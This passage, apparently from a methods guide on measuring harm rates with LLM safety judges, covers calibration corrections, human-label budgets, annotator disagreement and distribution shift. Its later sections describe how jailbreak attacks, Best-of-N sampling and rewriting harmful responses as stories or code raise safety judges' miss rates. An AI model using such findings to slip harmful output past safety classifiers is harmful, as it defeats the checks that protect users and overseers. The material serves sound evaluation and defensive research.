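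Rogan-Gladen keeps one advantage, which is that the labelled examples can have a different harm rate from the outputs under study. Suppose the evaluator deliberately chooses 100 harmful and 100 safe examples for calibration. The judge flags 94 of the 200 (47%) and people mark 100 (50%), so PPI adds the 3-point difference and wrongly raises the reported rate from 8.3% to 11.3%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 5%, because it uses each class's error rate separately. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true rate was 50% and the calibration set's rate varied from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased across that range.

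PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labelled examples are a random sample of the outputs being measured, or when the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection and can weight for it. Rogan-Gladen suits an existing labelled set with an artificial mix of classes, though it assumes that the judge has the same error rate within each class on new outputs as on the labelled ones.

### One calibration set for several models

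With the Rogan-Gladen correction, an evaluator comparing ten models can label outputs from one of them and reuse the judge's error rates for the other nine if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model.

A small departure from that assumption can make two equally harmful models appear different. Suppose both are harmful 5% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.96 on model A and 0.92 on model B, perhaps because B discusses the danger at length when it refuses. The judge flags 8.3% of A's outputs and 12.1% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 5.0% and 9.4%, so the correction increases the false gap from 3.8 points to 4.4. With a weaker judge, J is smaller and the increase is larger.

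*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a severe case on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
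| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the two models in the wrong order, and using one calibration for both more than doubled the error. Calibrating each model separately no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ gave the correct order, though it estimated the lead at three times its true size.

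An evaluator could have detected the problem in biology by checking the difference in J between the two models, because its interval excluded zero. The same check would not have revealed the problem on the benchmark's mathematics questions, where the interval included zero. Shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind on those questions, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0, although the true difference in accuracy was only 0.3 points. PPI++ estimated a deficit of 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

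PPI++ has the same problem if models share a calibration set. When the labels come from model C and the evaluator wants the harm rate of model A, the estimate is C's human-labelled harm rate plus λ times A's flagged rate minus C's. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, this difference in flagged rates is J times the difference in harm rates. The estimate is therefore right on average only if λ is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as Rogan-Gladen. When each model has its own calibration set, the best λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels.

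Checking whether J is stable requires human labels on outputs from every model, so sharing one calibration saves fewer labels than it first appears to. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a check that needs fewer labels. The evaluator learns how judge scores translate into reference labels on one model, then labels a few outputs from each of the others and tests whether the calibration's average error on them is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates for that model or declines to report a rate. In their experiment, the calibration worked for three variants of the base system but failed for one deliberately built to be unhelpful, which the test detected. A test on a few outputs can still miss an error of several points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

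### Planning the split between people and the judge

An evaluator who combines judge and human labels in the final estimate has to plan how many human labels to collect. Kim treats this as a two-stage design. The judge first rates all N outputs, and people then rate n of them, with the investigator setting each output's probability of selection. The estimate uses the judge's rating for every output and, where a human rating exists, adds the human rating minus the judge's, weighted up to represent the outputs that people did not rate. Because the investigator knows the selection probabilities, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge makes it less precise.

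Kim starts from n*, the number of human ratings the study would need with no judge at all, and asks which combinations of n and N give the same variance:

σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − R²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the human ratings and π is n/N, the share of outputs that people rate. R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the values that the judge's ratings predict for them. The first term in the brackets is the variance if people had rated all N outputs. The second is the penalty for using the judge on the rest, and it disappears if the judge predicts people perfectly. Solving for n gives:

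n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

Kim's example aims for the precision of 200 human ratings, with an R² of 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, the number of human ratings needed, n, is 0.30/(0.005 − 0.00035), which rounds up to 65. With 100 human ratings, 400 judge ratings are enough.

However many judge ratings there are, n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example. Going from 2,000 judge ratings to infinitely many would reduce the number of human labels needed by only five. With an R² of 0.1 and a target of 100, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human labels needed from 95 to 92.

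The method's weak point is R², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. If the pilot gives 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, the 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings together are only as precise as about 126 human ratings, instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R². The framework also treats the human rating as correct and does not account for disagreement between raters.

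When the judge is better on some kinds of output than on others, people should label more of the kinds it handles badly. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The design that needs the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101 by the same formula, so the saving is modest. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, for groups with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1.

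A similar rule applies when comparing two systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences, where each difference is one system's score minus the other's on the same input. On six machine-translation datasets, scoring both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs. A judge could therefore be good at estimating one model's harm rate but save few labels when comparing two models, if it detects harm but can't identify which of two similar responses is worse.

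### A limit on the saving

An R² of 0.70 cuts the number of human labels needed by up to 70%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the cut cannot exceed 50% when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's score. On a safety benchmark, that score is the model's share of safe outputs.

Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to prove that no unbiased method beats PPI++ when scores are yes-or-no and the labelled sample is random. Any such method therefore needs at least 1 − R² times the original number of human labels. They then prove that R² is at most 0.5 under their condition.

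For a safety judge, the second step has a simple form. If agreement is no higher than the share of safe outputs, the judge makes at least as many errors as there are harmful outputs. Its errors are misses and false flags, and the harmful outputs are misses and correct flags. Taking the misses away from both sides leaves at least as many false flags as correct ones, which means the judge's precision is at most one half. For a given precision, R² is largest when the judge misses nothing, and then it equals (precision − harm rate)/(1 − harm rate), which is always below the precision. R² is therefore below one half as well. (This argument is for a judge that flags harmful outputs more often than safe ones. The 50% minimum on agreement rules out a judge that is informative because it is usually wrong.)

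The condition means that the judge agrees with people no more often than it would by always answering "safe". The judge in the worked example does slightly better than that, agreeing with people on 95.7% of outputs when 95% are safe. Its R² is 0.46, which is why PPI++ needed 980 human labels in the table, compared with 1,820 when using human labels alone.

The same judge saves very different amounts on different models, even if its sensitivity and specificity never change:

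| Harm rate | Precision | R² | Most that the judge can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 0.16 | 16% of human labels |
| 5% | 54% | 0.46 | 46% |
| 50% | 96% | 0.74 | 74% |

A judge of fixed quality becomes less useful for measuring models' safety as the models become safer. On a jailbreak benchmark where half the attacks succeed, the judge can replace three-quarters of the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, judges such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet would at best have less than doubled the value of each human label for nearly every model. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer helped, but the value of each label still less than doubled for models as good as the judge or slightly weaker, such as GPT-4 judged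 by Llama 3.1 405B.

Claims of larger savings can be true when the judge makes fewer errors than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's errors, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, so with a judge that makes a quarter as many errors, each label could replace up to eight labels used without a judge. Kim's reduction from 200 labels to 65 assumes an R² of 0.70. With a 5% harm rate and a sensitivity of 0.90, a judge would need a specificity of about 98.8% to reach that R².

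Landesberg and Narayan report 99% accuracy in ranking pairs of systems at a fourteenth of the cost, with reference labels for 5% of 4,961 prompts. The cost figure follows from their set-up, in which a reference label costs 16 times as much as a judge score. Reference labels for all five systems on every prompt would cost about 397,000 units, while judge scores for all of them plus one shared set of about 248 reference labels would cost about 28,800. The saving is therefore relative to labelling everything, not to the smallest number of labels that would give the same margin. Ranking systems also takes fewer labels than measuring their rates when the systems are far apart. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows how well a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not how many human labels a safety team would save.

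### Very small calibration sets

The formulas for PPI++ assume that the evaluator knows the best weight for the judge. In practice, the evaluator estimates the weight from the same labels as the correction, and the estimate can be badly wrong when there are few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that adjusts the weight for this uncertainty. The package does not report a corrected result if there are fewer than 15 human labels or fewer than 50 judged items. Arawjo bases the minimum of 15 loosely on simulations, where false positives became hardest to control at that size, and on earlier work that found PPI sometimes did worse than human labels alone when there were very few labels.

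The simulations covered 2,046 scenarios for each of nine standard statistical tests, all with no real difference between the groups. The corrected tests kept their false-positive rates close to the intended 5%, provided people had labelled a random subset, but tests on raw judge scores often did not. Models A and B in the example above are equally harmful, yet the judge flags 8.3% of one model's outputs and 12.1% of the other's. With 1,000 outputs each, a standard test would report a significant difference (p ≈ 0.005), and more outputs would make the false result look stronger.

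For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, Arawjo found that false positives were most likely when measures of agreement with people were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error but a small systematic error produces wrong differences that are very consistent. For yes-or-no labels, a higher Cohen's kappa reduced the risk but never removed it.

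Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a judge if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and not to use it below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label combined with the judge is about as informative as one and a half human labels alone. The squared correlation of the judge in the worked example is 0.46 at a harm rate of 5%, which is high enough, but 0.16 at 1%, which is too low. An evaluator can't confirm either figure with a handful of labels. At a harm rate of 5%, a random sample of 15 outputs has a 46% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the correlation can't be calculated. The chance falls to 8% with 50 labels and below 1% with 100.

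## When annotators disagree

The calculations so far treated every human label as correct. In practice, people misread responses, get tired and apply the same rule differently on different days. These errors lower a judge's measured accuracy even when the judge is right.

### Random errors in the labels

Suppose a judge gives the true label with probability a, and a person gives the wrong label with probability e, regardless of whether the judge is right. With yes-or-no labels, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

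agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a judge with an accuracy of 0.90 and labels with an error rate e of 0.05, the expected agreement is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. A perfect judge would agree with 95% of the labels. An evaluator who knows e can recover the judge's accuracy as (agreement − e)/(1 − 2e).

The formula depends on human and judge errors being independent. If every human error fell on an output that the judge also got wrong, agreement would be 95%, and if none did, it would be 85%. People and judges tend to get the same hard outputs wrong, so the formula may understate agreement. It also fails when all the annotators share a bias, which adding annotators can't fix.

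Label errors distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when harm is rare. In the worked example, 950 of 1,000 outputs are safe. With a 5% error rate, people would label about 48 of the safe outputs and 48 of the 50 harmful ones as harmful, so about half of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. The judge correctly passes nearly all of the mislabelled safe outputs, but each pass counts as a miss. Measured sensitivity therefore falls from 90% to 47%, while overall agreement falls only from 95.7% to 91.1%. Collecting more labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around 47%.

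Taking a majority vote removes most random errors:

| Labels per output | Error rate of the majority label | Outputs labelled harmful (true number 50) | Measured sensitivity (true value 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 57 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 51 | 88% |

Collecting three labels for every output would take 2,000 extra labels. Collecting two more labels only for the 95 or so outputs that the first person called harmful takes about 190, and raises measured sensitivity to about 82%. The choice of which outputs to relabel should depend on the first human label, because rechecking only the cases where the judge disagreed with it would favour the judge.

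### Agreement between people as a benchmark

Evaluators often compare how often a judge agrees with people to how often two people agree with each other. This is useful because a judge that matches annotators 80% of the time looks much better if the annotators match each other only 80% of the time. But a judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. With binary labels, two annotators who independently make errors on 5% of outputs agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), while a perfect judge would agree with either of them 95% of the time.

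The gap is larger when the reference is a majority vote. A perfect judge would match the majority of three such annotators on 99.3% of outputs. A judge with an 8% error rate would match it on 91.4%, which is higher than the 90.5% agreement between two annotators, even though each annotator is more accurate than the judge. A fair comparison scores the judge and an annotator against the same reference and excludes that annotator's vote from it, because an annotator who helps decide the majority agrees with it slightly more often than an equally accurate outsider would.

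Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Risk* that LLM judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The study scores reasoning models' visible reasoning and final answers from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles, and counts 4 or more as unsafe. Three people and two LLM judges scored the same 80 samples. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa on the unsafe label.

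| | Judge and judge | Person and person | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.717 | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Final answers | 0.748 | 0.683 | 0.741 |

We would expect this pattern if the judges made fewer random errors than the people did. The judges also agreed with people almost as well as with each other, so there is little sign here that the models share a boundary between safe and unsafe that people don't.

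Each annotator gave 1,600 scores, covering 80 samples on 20 principles, but scores for the same text are related. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the 1,600 scores would be equivalent to about 550 independent ones. Li and colleagues also balanced the 80 samples across types of failure, whereas in the full data one type, unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, made up less than 1% of cases for 13 of the 15 models. The kappas could be much lower on data with so few failures.

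Annotators can also agree often because one label is much more common than the other. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, had two annotators check the quality of 160 generated test scenarios for AI agents. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched on 147 scenarios, or 91.9%. But they gave only 13 fails between them, one on each of the 13 scenarios where they disagreed, so they never failed the same scenario. Two people who each passed a random 96% of scenarios would have agreed about as often.

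### Dropping the disputed cases

Jia and colleagues also checked the judge that decides whether an agent behaved safely. They took 160 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages and actions, and had two people label each one as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's label.

| Comparison | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with annotator | 128 of 160 | 80.0% |
| Judge with each individual label | 250 of 320 | 78.1% |
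| Judge with the shared label where annotators agreed | 109 of 128 | 85.2% |

The two annotators disagreed on 32 trajectories. Any answer the judge gave on these matched one annotator and contradicted the other, so the judge scored 50% on them. Dropping these cases raises its overall score from 78.1% to 85.2%. If a third person settled all 32, the judge's agreement on the full set could be anywhere from 68% to 88%.

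Whether it is reasonable to drop these cases depends on why the annotators disagreed. If they made independent random errors at the same rate, agreement of 80% means that each was wrong about 11% of the time. By the formula above, the judge's accuracy is then about 86%, close to the 85.2% on undisputed cases. If the disputed trajectories are harder, the judge probably does worse on them too, and the 85.2% applies only to the easier four-fifths of the sample. The judge in *Jailbreak Distillation*, for instance, did worse on conversations on which the experts disagreed.

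Two labels per trajectory can't show whether annotators disagreed because of carelessness or because the cases are unclear, but several more labels on the 32 disputed cases could. Most new annotators would choose the same answer if the disagreement came from carelessness, but they would also split if the cases are unclear. Jia and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement as ambiguity in borderline trajectories, which suggests that at least some of the cases are unclear.

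Agreement among the four LLM judges in the study was mostly above 85%, higher than among the annotators. But the judges may share a mistaken boundary between safe and unsafe, so adding more of them would not settle the question.

### More examples or more annotators

A team that can afford 300 ratings could label 300 outputs once or 100 outputs three times. For estimating an average, such as the harm rate, labelling each output once gives the narrowest interval. The effective sample size formula for responses that share a prompt applies here, with r as the correlation between two people's labels for the same output. If r is 0.6, three ratings on each of 100 outputs give the same precision as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 136, independent ratings. At a harm rate of 20%, labelling 100 outputs three times gives a margin of 6.7 points, compared with 4.5 points for labelling 300 outputs once.

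That narrower interval is for the average label, which random errors can move away from the true rate. One label per output is also not enough to measure disagreement or form a consensus label. A compromise is to label most outputs once and a random subset twice. If two people agree on 90.5% of a subset of 100, the margin of error on their agreement rate is about 6 percentage points. Each person's error rate is between about 2% and 8%, assuming their errors are independent and equally common.

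Some research recommends far more ratings per example. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, with a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per example could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. Recommendations differ largely because researchers are trying to measure different things. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes recovering a single true label despite annotator errors from matching the distribution of labels that people give. The distribution matters when more than one label is defensible.

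Suppose 60% of people would call an output harmful and 40% would call it safe, both with good reasons. Two people chosen at random would agree 52% of the time, and a judge that gives a single verdict would match a random person at most 60% of the time. An evaluator could check whether the judge gives a probability near 60%, but this takes many ratings. Three annotators can only produce a share of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and even with 40 annotators the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

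*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested the trade-off on existing data. In one dataset, DICES-350, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety. The researchers repeatedly resampled conversations and raters to create a human reference and two simulated models. One model copied the human ratings, and the other did the same but with a fraction of its responses randomly altered. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably show the altered model to be worse.

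With 30% of responses altered, comparing majority labels on DICES-350 took 5,000 ratings (40 people rating each of 125 conversations), while comparing the average difference between label distributions took only 1,000 (100 people rating each of 10 conversations). On a dataset of toxic comments, a single rating per comment worked best for comparing majority labels. The best number of ratings per item therefore depended on both the dataset and the measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also cites work by Dorner and Hardt in which, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling more examples can be better than repeating ratings when the budget is large.

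Pandita and colleagues also show why datasets should record who gave each rating. A strict rater is strict on every conversation, so that person's ratings are not independent of each other. When the simulation ignored this, the p-value for the majority-label comparison on DICES-350 fell from 0.045 to 0.019, making the evidence look stronger than it was. On the toxicity data, keeping each group of raters together with its batch of comments raised the number of ratings needed for the same comparison from 500 to 2,500.

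These figures don't translate directly into sample sizes for a safety judge. The simulated models give many responses to each example, as a group of people would, while a judge usually gives one verdict. Ten conversations would also be far too few to cover the ways a judge can miss harm.

### The alternative annotator test

A developer may want to know whether a judge can take an annotator's place, which is a different question from how often it is right. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the judge with each annotator in turn:

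1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of examples.
2. The evaluator leaves one annotator out. For each example, the evaluator calculates the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the excluded annotator.
3. The judge gets a point if its share is at least as high as the excluded annotator's. The annotator gets a point under the same rule, so a tie gives both a point.
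4. The evaluator averages the points and uses a paired t-test to check whether the judge's average is significantly above the annotator's average minus a cost margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator and applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which makes each test stricter because running several related tests increases the chance of a false win.
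6. The winning rate is the share of annotators that the judge beats. The judge passes if this is at least one half, which means beating two annotators out of three.

Calderon and colleagues recommend three annotators because two provide no consensus to compare against. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

For example, suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 outputs, and the evaluator leaves out A. The judge and A tie on 80 outputs. The judge sides with B and C against A on 8, and A sides with B and C against the judge on 12. Ties count for both, so the judge's average is 0.88 and A's is 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the judge beats A (p ≈ 0.0003), even though A agreed with B and C more often. With a margin of 0.1, it does not (p ≈ 0.09). A judge that passes can therefore be somewhat worse than a person, but close enough to justify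 the saving.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges on ten datasets, repeatedly sampling three annotators and varying the number of examples. With a margin of 0.2, the best judge for each dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 examples, and in half the cases with fewer than 50, so they recommend 50 to 100. The stricter margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

The judge failed on LGBTeen, MT-Bench and SummEval, regardless of the number of examples used to test it. LGBTeen contains expert ratings of the emotional support that chatbots give to queer young people, MT-Bench asks which of two chatbot conversations is better, and SummEval contains ratings of summaries. Testing on more examples can show that a judge is within the margin but can't bring it there, whereas a better prompt sometimes could. With four labelled examples in the prompt and a margin of 0.2, some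 judges had average winning rates above one half on LGBTeen and SummEval, but none did on MT-Bench.

Results also varied between criteria in the same dataset. On LGBTeen, every model passed for sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten criteria.

A judge can pass because the annotators it is compared with are unreliable. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise reporting how well the annotators agree and using a smaller margin when agreement is low.

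Calderon and colleagues also prove that a judge that always gives the majority label gets a full score against every annotator. An excluded annotator who voted with the majority ties with the judge, and one who voted against it can't have more support than the judge among the remaining annotators. This is another way a judge can exceed human agreement, but it also means that a judge can score well by siding with the majority even when the minority is right. For hate speech, they note that often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises the offence. They suggest giving more weight to such flags or to particular annotators.

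The rule for combining annotators' labels can matter a great deal when harm is subtle. If three annotators each independently notice 60% of the harmful outputs, a majority vote catches 65% of them, while counting an output as harmful when anyone flags it catches 94%. If each annotator also wrongly flags 5% of safe outputs, the single-flag rule mislabels 14% of safe outputs as harmful, compared with 0.7% for a majority vote.

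### Passing the test when harm is rare

Passing the alternative annotator test does not show that a judge is safe to use for rare harms. Suppose three perfect annotators label 100 outputs, five of which are harmful, and the judge labels all of them safe. The judge ties with each annotator on 95 outputs and loses on five. Under the test, it still beats all three annotators with a margin of 0.2, and even with the stricter margin of 0.1, after the correction for multiple tests.

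Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which affected one of their own results. On SummEval's factual consistency criterion, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B was the only model that gave it about as often, and the only one to pass when the prompt contained no examples.

Their remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. In the example above, the five harmful outputs would together count as much as the 95 safe ones, and the judge that never flags anything would fail. But the weights reduce the effective sample size from 100 to 19. To raise it to between 50 and 100 at a harm rate of 5%, three people would each have to label about 260 to 530 random outputs.

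Even then, the margin allows a judge to miss many harmful outputs. With perfect annotators, a margin of 0.2 and enough examples, a judge that never flagged harmless outputs could miss almost 40% of harmful ones and still pass the weighted test. A developer who needs to know how often the judge misses harm still has to measure its sensitivity directly.

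## When new outputs differ from the labelled ones

Every sample-size formula so far assumes that the labelled examples are a random draw from the outputs the judge will later label. Safety testing often breaks that assumption, because testers keep trying new attacks on new models. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift.

Extra labels from the old source don't protect against a change in the outputs. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful outputs written as prose but only 50% of those written as computer code. If code makes up 10% of the harmful outputs in the test set, measured sensitivity is about 90%, and labelling 10,000 harmful outputs would measure it to within 0.6 percentage points. If a new attack then raises the share of code to 60%, sensitivity falls to 68%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

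The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when only the harm rate changes. But when the kind of output changes, the judge's sensitivity and specificity can change too. If they do, a correction based on the old values gives the wrong rate.

### New attacks, new models and new kinds of harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three shifts that are common in safety testing. Attack shift occurs when a jailbreak distorts the model's answers, for example by garbling them. Model shift occurs when a judge that was checked on one model's outputs has to label another model's, which may be phrased differently. Data shift occurs when the subject changes, for example from explicit violence to subtle propaganda, which may be harder to recognise.

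Responses to jailbreak attacks can be hard to judge, even for a purpose-built system. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* labelled 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. At those error rates, it would flag about 42% of responses from a model that gives hazardous responses 10% of the time. The consortium reports that trained annotators also find responses to attacks harder to judge than responses to unmodified prompts, especially when the text is encoded or written as a story. It considers the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to each other, but warns that errors may vary across attacks, hazards and systems, and so may not cancel out.

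The type of harm can matter as much. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their judge on 600 labelled responses. The judge missed 5 of 44 successful jailbreaks about cyberattacks (11%, interval 5% to 24%) but 20 of 60 about biology (33%, interval 23% to 46%).

### The original validation of StrongREJECT

StrongREJECT is a widely used jailbreak judge, and its first validation was broader than most. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because many earlier judges counted any non-refusal as a success, even if it was useless to an attacker. A language model classifies each response as a refusal or not and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Refusals score 0, and other responses get the average of the two ratings, rescaled to 0–1.

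Five paid workers rated the harmfulness of 1,361 responses, which came from four models, 17 jailbreak methods and 60 harmful requests. The researchers treated the median rating as correct. On the same 0-to-1 scale, StrongREJECT's scores differed from the human ones by 0.077 on average, and by 0.196 for responses that people scored above zero. The published averages imply that people scored only about 24% of the responses above zero, so the overall average mostly reflects responses that people scored zero.

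Coverage was also uneven, because the workers stopped when the $2,500 budget ran out. They rated all 17 methods for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, but only nine for Llama 2 and four for GPT-4. That is 47 of the 68 combinations of method and model, with about 29 responses in each. Souly and colleagues added Dolphin because few of the jailbreaks worked on the other three models, so many of the harmful examples probably came from it.

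Within that range, Souly and colleagues found no jailbreak method on which StrongREJECT's scores differed substantially from human ones. They then used it to score 37 methods, at least 20 of which had no human labels. The models they tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which were not in the validation either.

### Accuracy near 50% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether judges remain accurate when attacks and models vary. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an established jailbreak benchmark, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and with four attacks. People labelled 6,642 of the responses, including at least 105 for every combination of attack and model. The researchers then compared four other judges with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half safe for each combination.

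Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this subset. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier, a Llama 2 model trained to recognise harmful behaviour, was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the time on those of a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The published averages for individual judges include 51%, 54% and 59%.

Moving a judge's cut-off didn't help. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random safe one, so 0.5 means the scores carry no information. When a judge called JailJudge scored Llama 3.1 8B's responses, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges in adversarial testing do little better than chance.

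Errors in the human labels can't explain such low figures. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them. If 5% of all labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced subset. Comparisons between single combinations are less certain. Each combination has an average of 137 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so neither 45% nor 58% is clearly different from 50%. The margins are probably wider than that, because all the responses answer the same 100 requests.

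### The effect of labelling only flagged outputs

A larger problem is how the researchers chose which responses to label. They first ran a version of StrongREJECT on every response, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. Most attack attempts fail, so the researchers considered it too expensive to label the rest. People found 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% were harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

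This selection can make a good judge score no better than chance. The judge in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, and flags 45 harmful outputs and 38 safe ones. If an evaluator drew equal numbers of harmful and safe outputs from those 83 and ran the same judge again, it would flag them all and score 50%. A different judge would also score 50% if it made the same mistakes, but would score 93% if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's.

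Accuracy near 50% therefore shows that the other judges couldn't separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false ones. This matters for jailbreak research because researchers might use a second judge as an easy way to check the first. The figure doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on all outputs, which include the plain refusals that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

A precision of 22% also doesn't prove that StrongREJECT is a poor judge, because the judge in the worked example would have the same precision if 1.2% of outputs were harmful. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 attempts that all produce safe responses. In one of the paper's examples, Best-of-N had the highest attack success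 rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

The correction in that example multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which removes false flags but doesn't add back missed harm. For single outputs, the full calculation is:

harm rate = flagged rate × precision + passed rate × share of passed outputs that are harmful

In the worked example, the first part gives 4.5% and the second adds the missing 0.5%. Schwinn and colleagues have no labels for the second part, so their data can't be used to estimate how often any judge misses harm across all outputs. Labelling 300 random passed responses and finding none harmful would have put an upper bound of about 1% on the harmful share. Up to 100 harmful responses could still be missed in 10,000 attempts, so their concern about cost is reasonable for Best-of-N, but less so for direct requests.

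Results on another set of difficult responses are much better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, with all refusals removed. People had labelled 73 of them (also 22%) harmful. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model using StrongREJECT's written rubric was right 93.0% of the time. The published scores imply that it correctly classified 65 of the 73 harmful responses and 242 of the 257 safe ones, so it would score about 92% on a balanced sample.

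The two studies used different versions of StrongREJECT, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Schwinn and colleagues used a small model trained on the rubric version's scores. But Mu's result shows that judges can sort non-refusals when the sample isn't limited to responses that one judge has flagged.

### Writing style

A controlled experiment shows that a shift in style can raise a judge's miss rate even if the harmful content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe responses, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten responses, and their labels matched the original labels 99% to 100% of the time.

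| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original (of 50) | Harmful responses missed, as stories (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% on stories. With only 50 harmful responses, the confidence interval for the 36% figure runs from 24% to 50%. The increase is more certain than that interval suggests, because both tests used the same 50 responses and the classifier missed at least 12 that it had caught before. Its overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, because it also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses. Every judge was slightly more accurate on lists.

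A jailbreak that asks for a story, or a new model that writes in a more literary style, could produce the same shift without anyone intending to mislead the judge. Deliberate attempts to mislead judges can do far more damage, as Eiras and colleagues found for all four judges. A test set of ordinary outputs doesn't measure that damage.

### Opposite errors on the same responses

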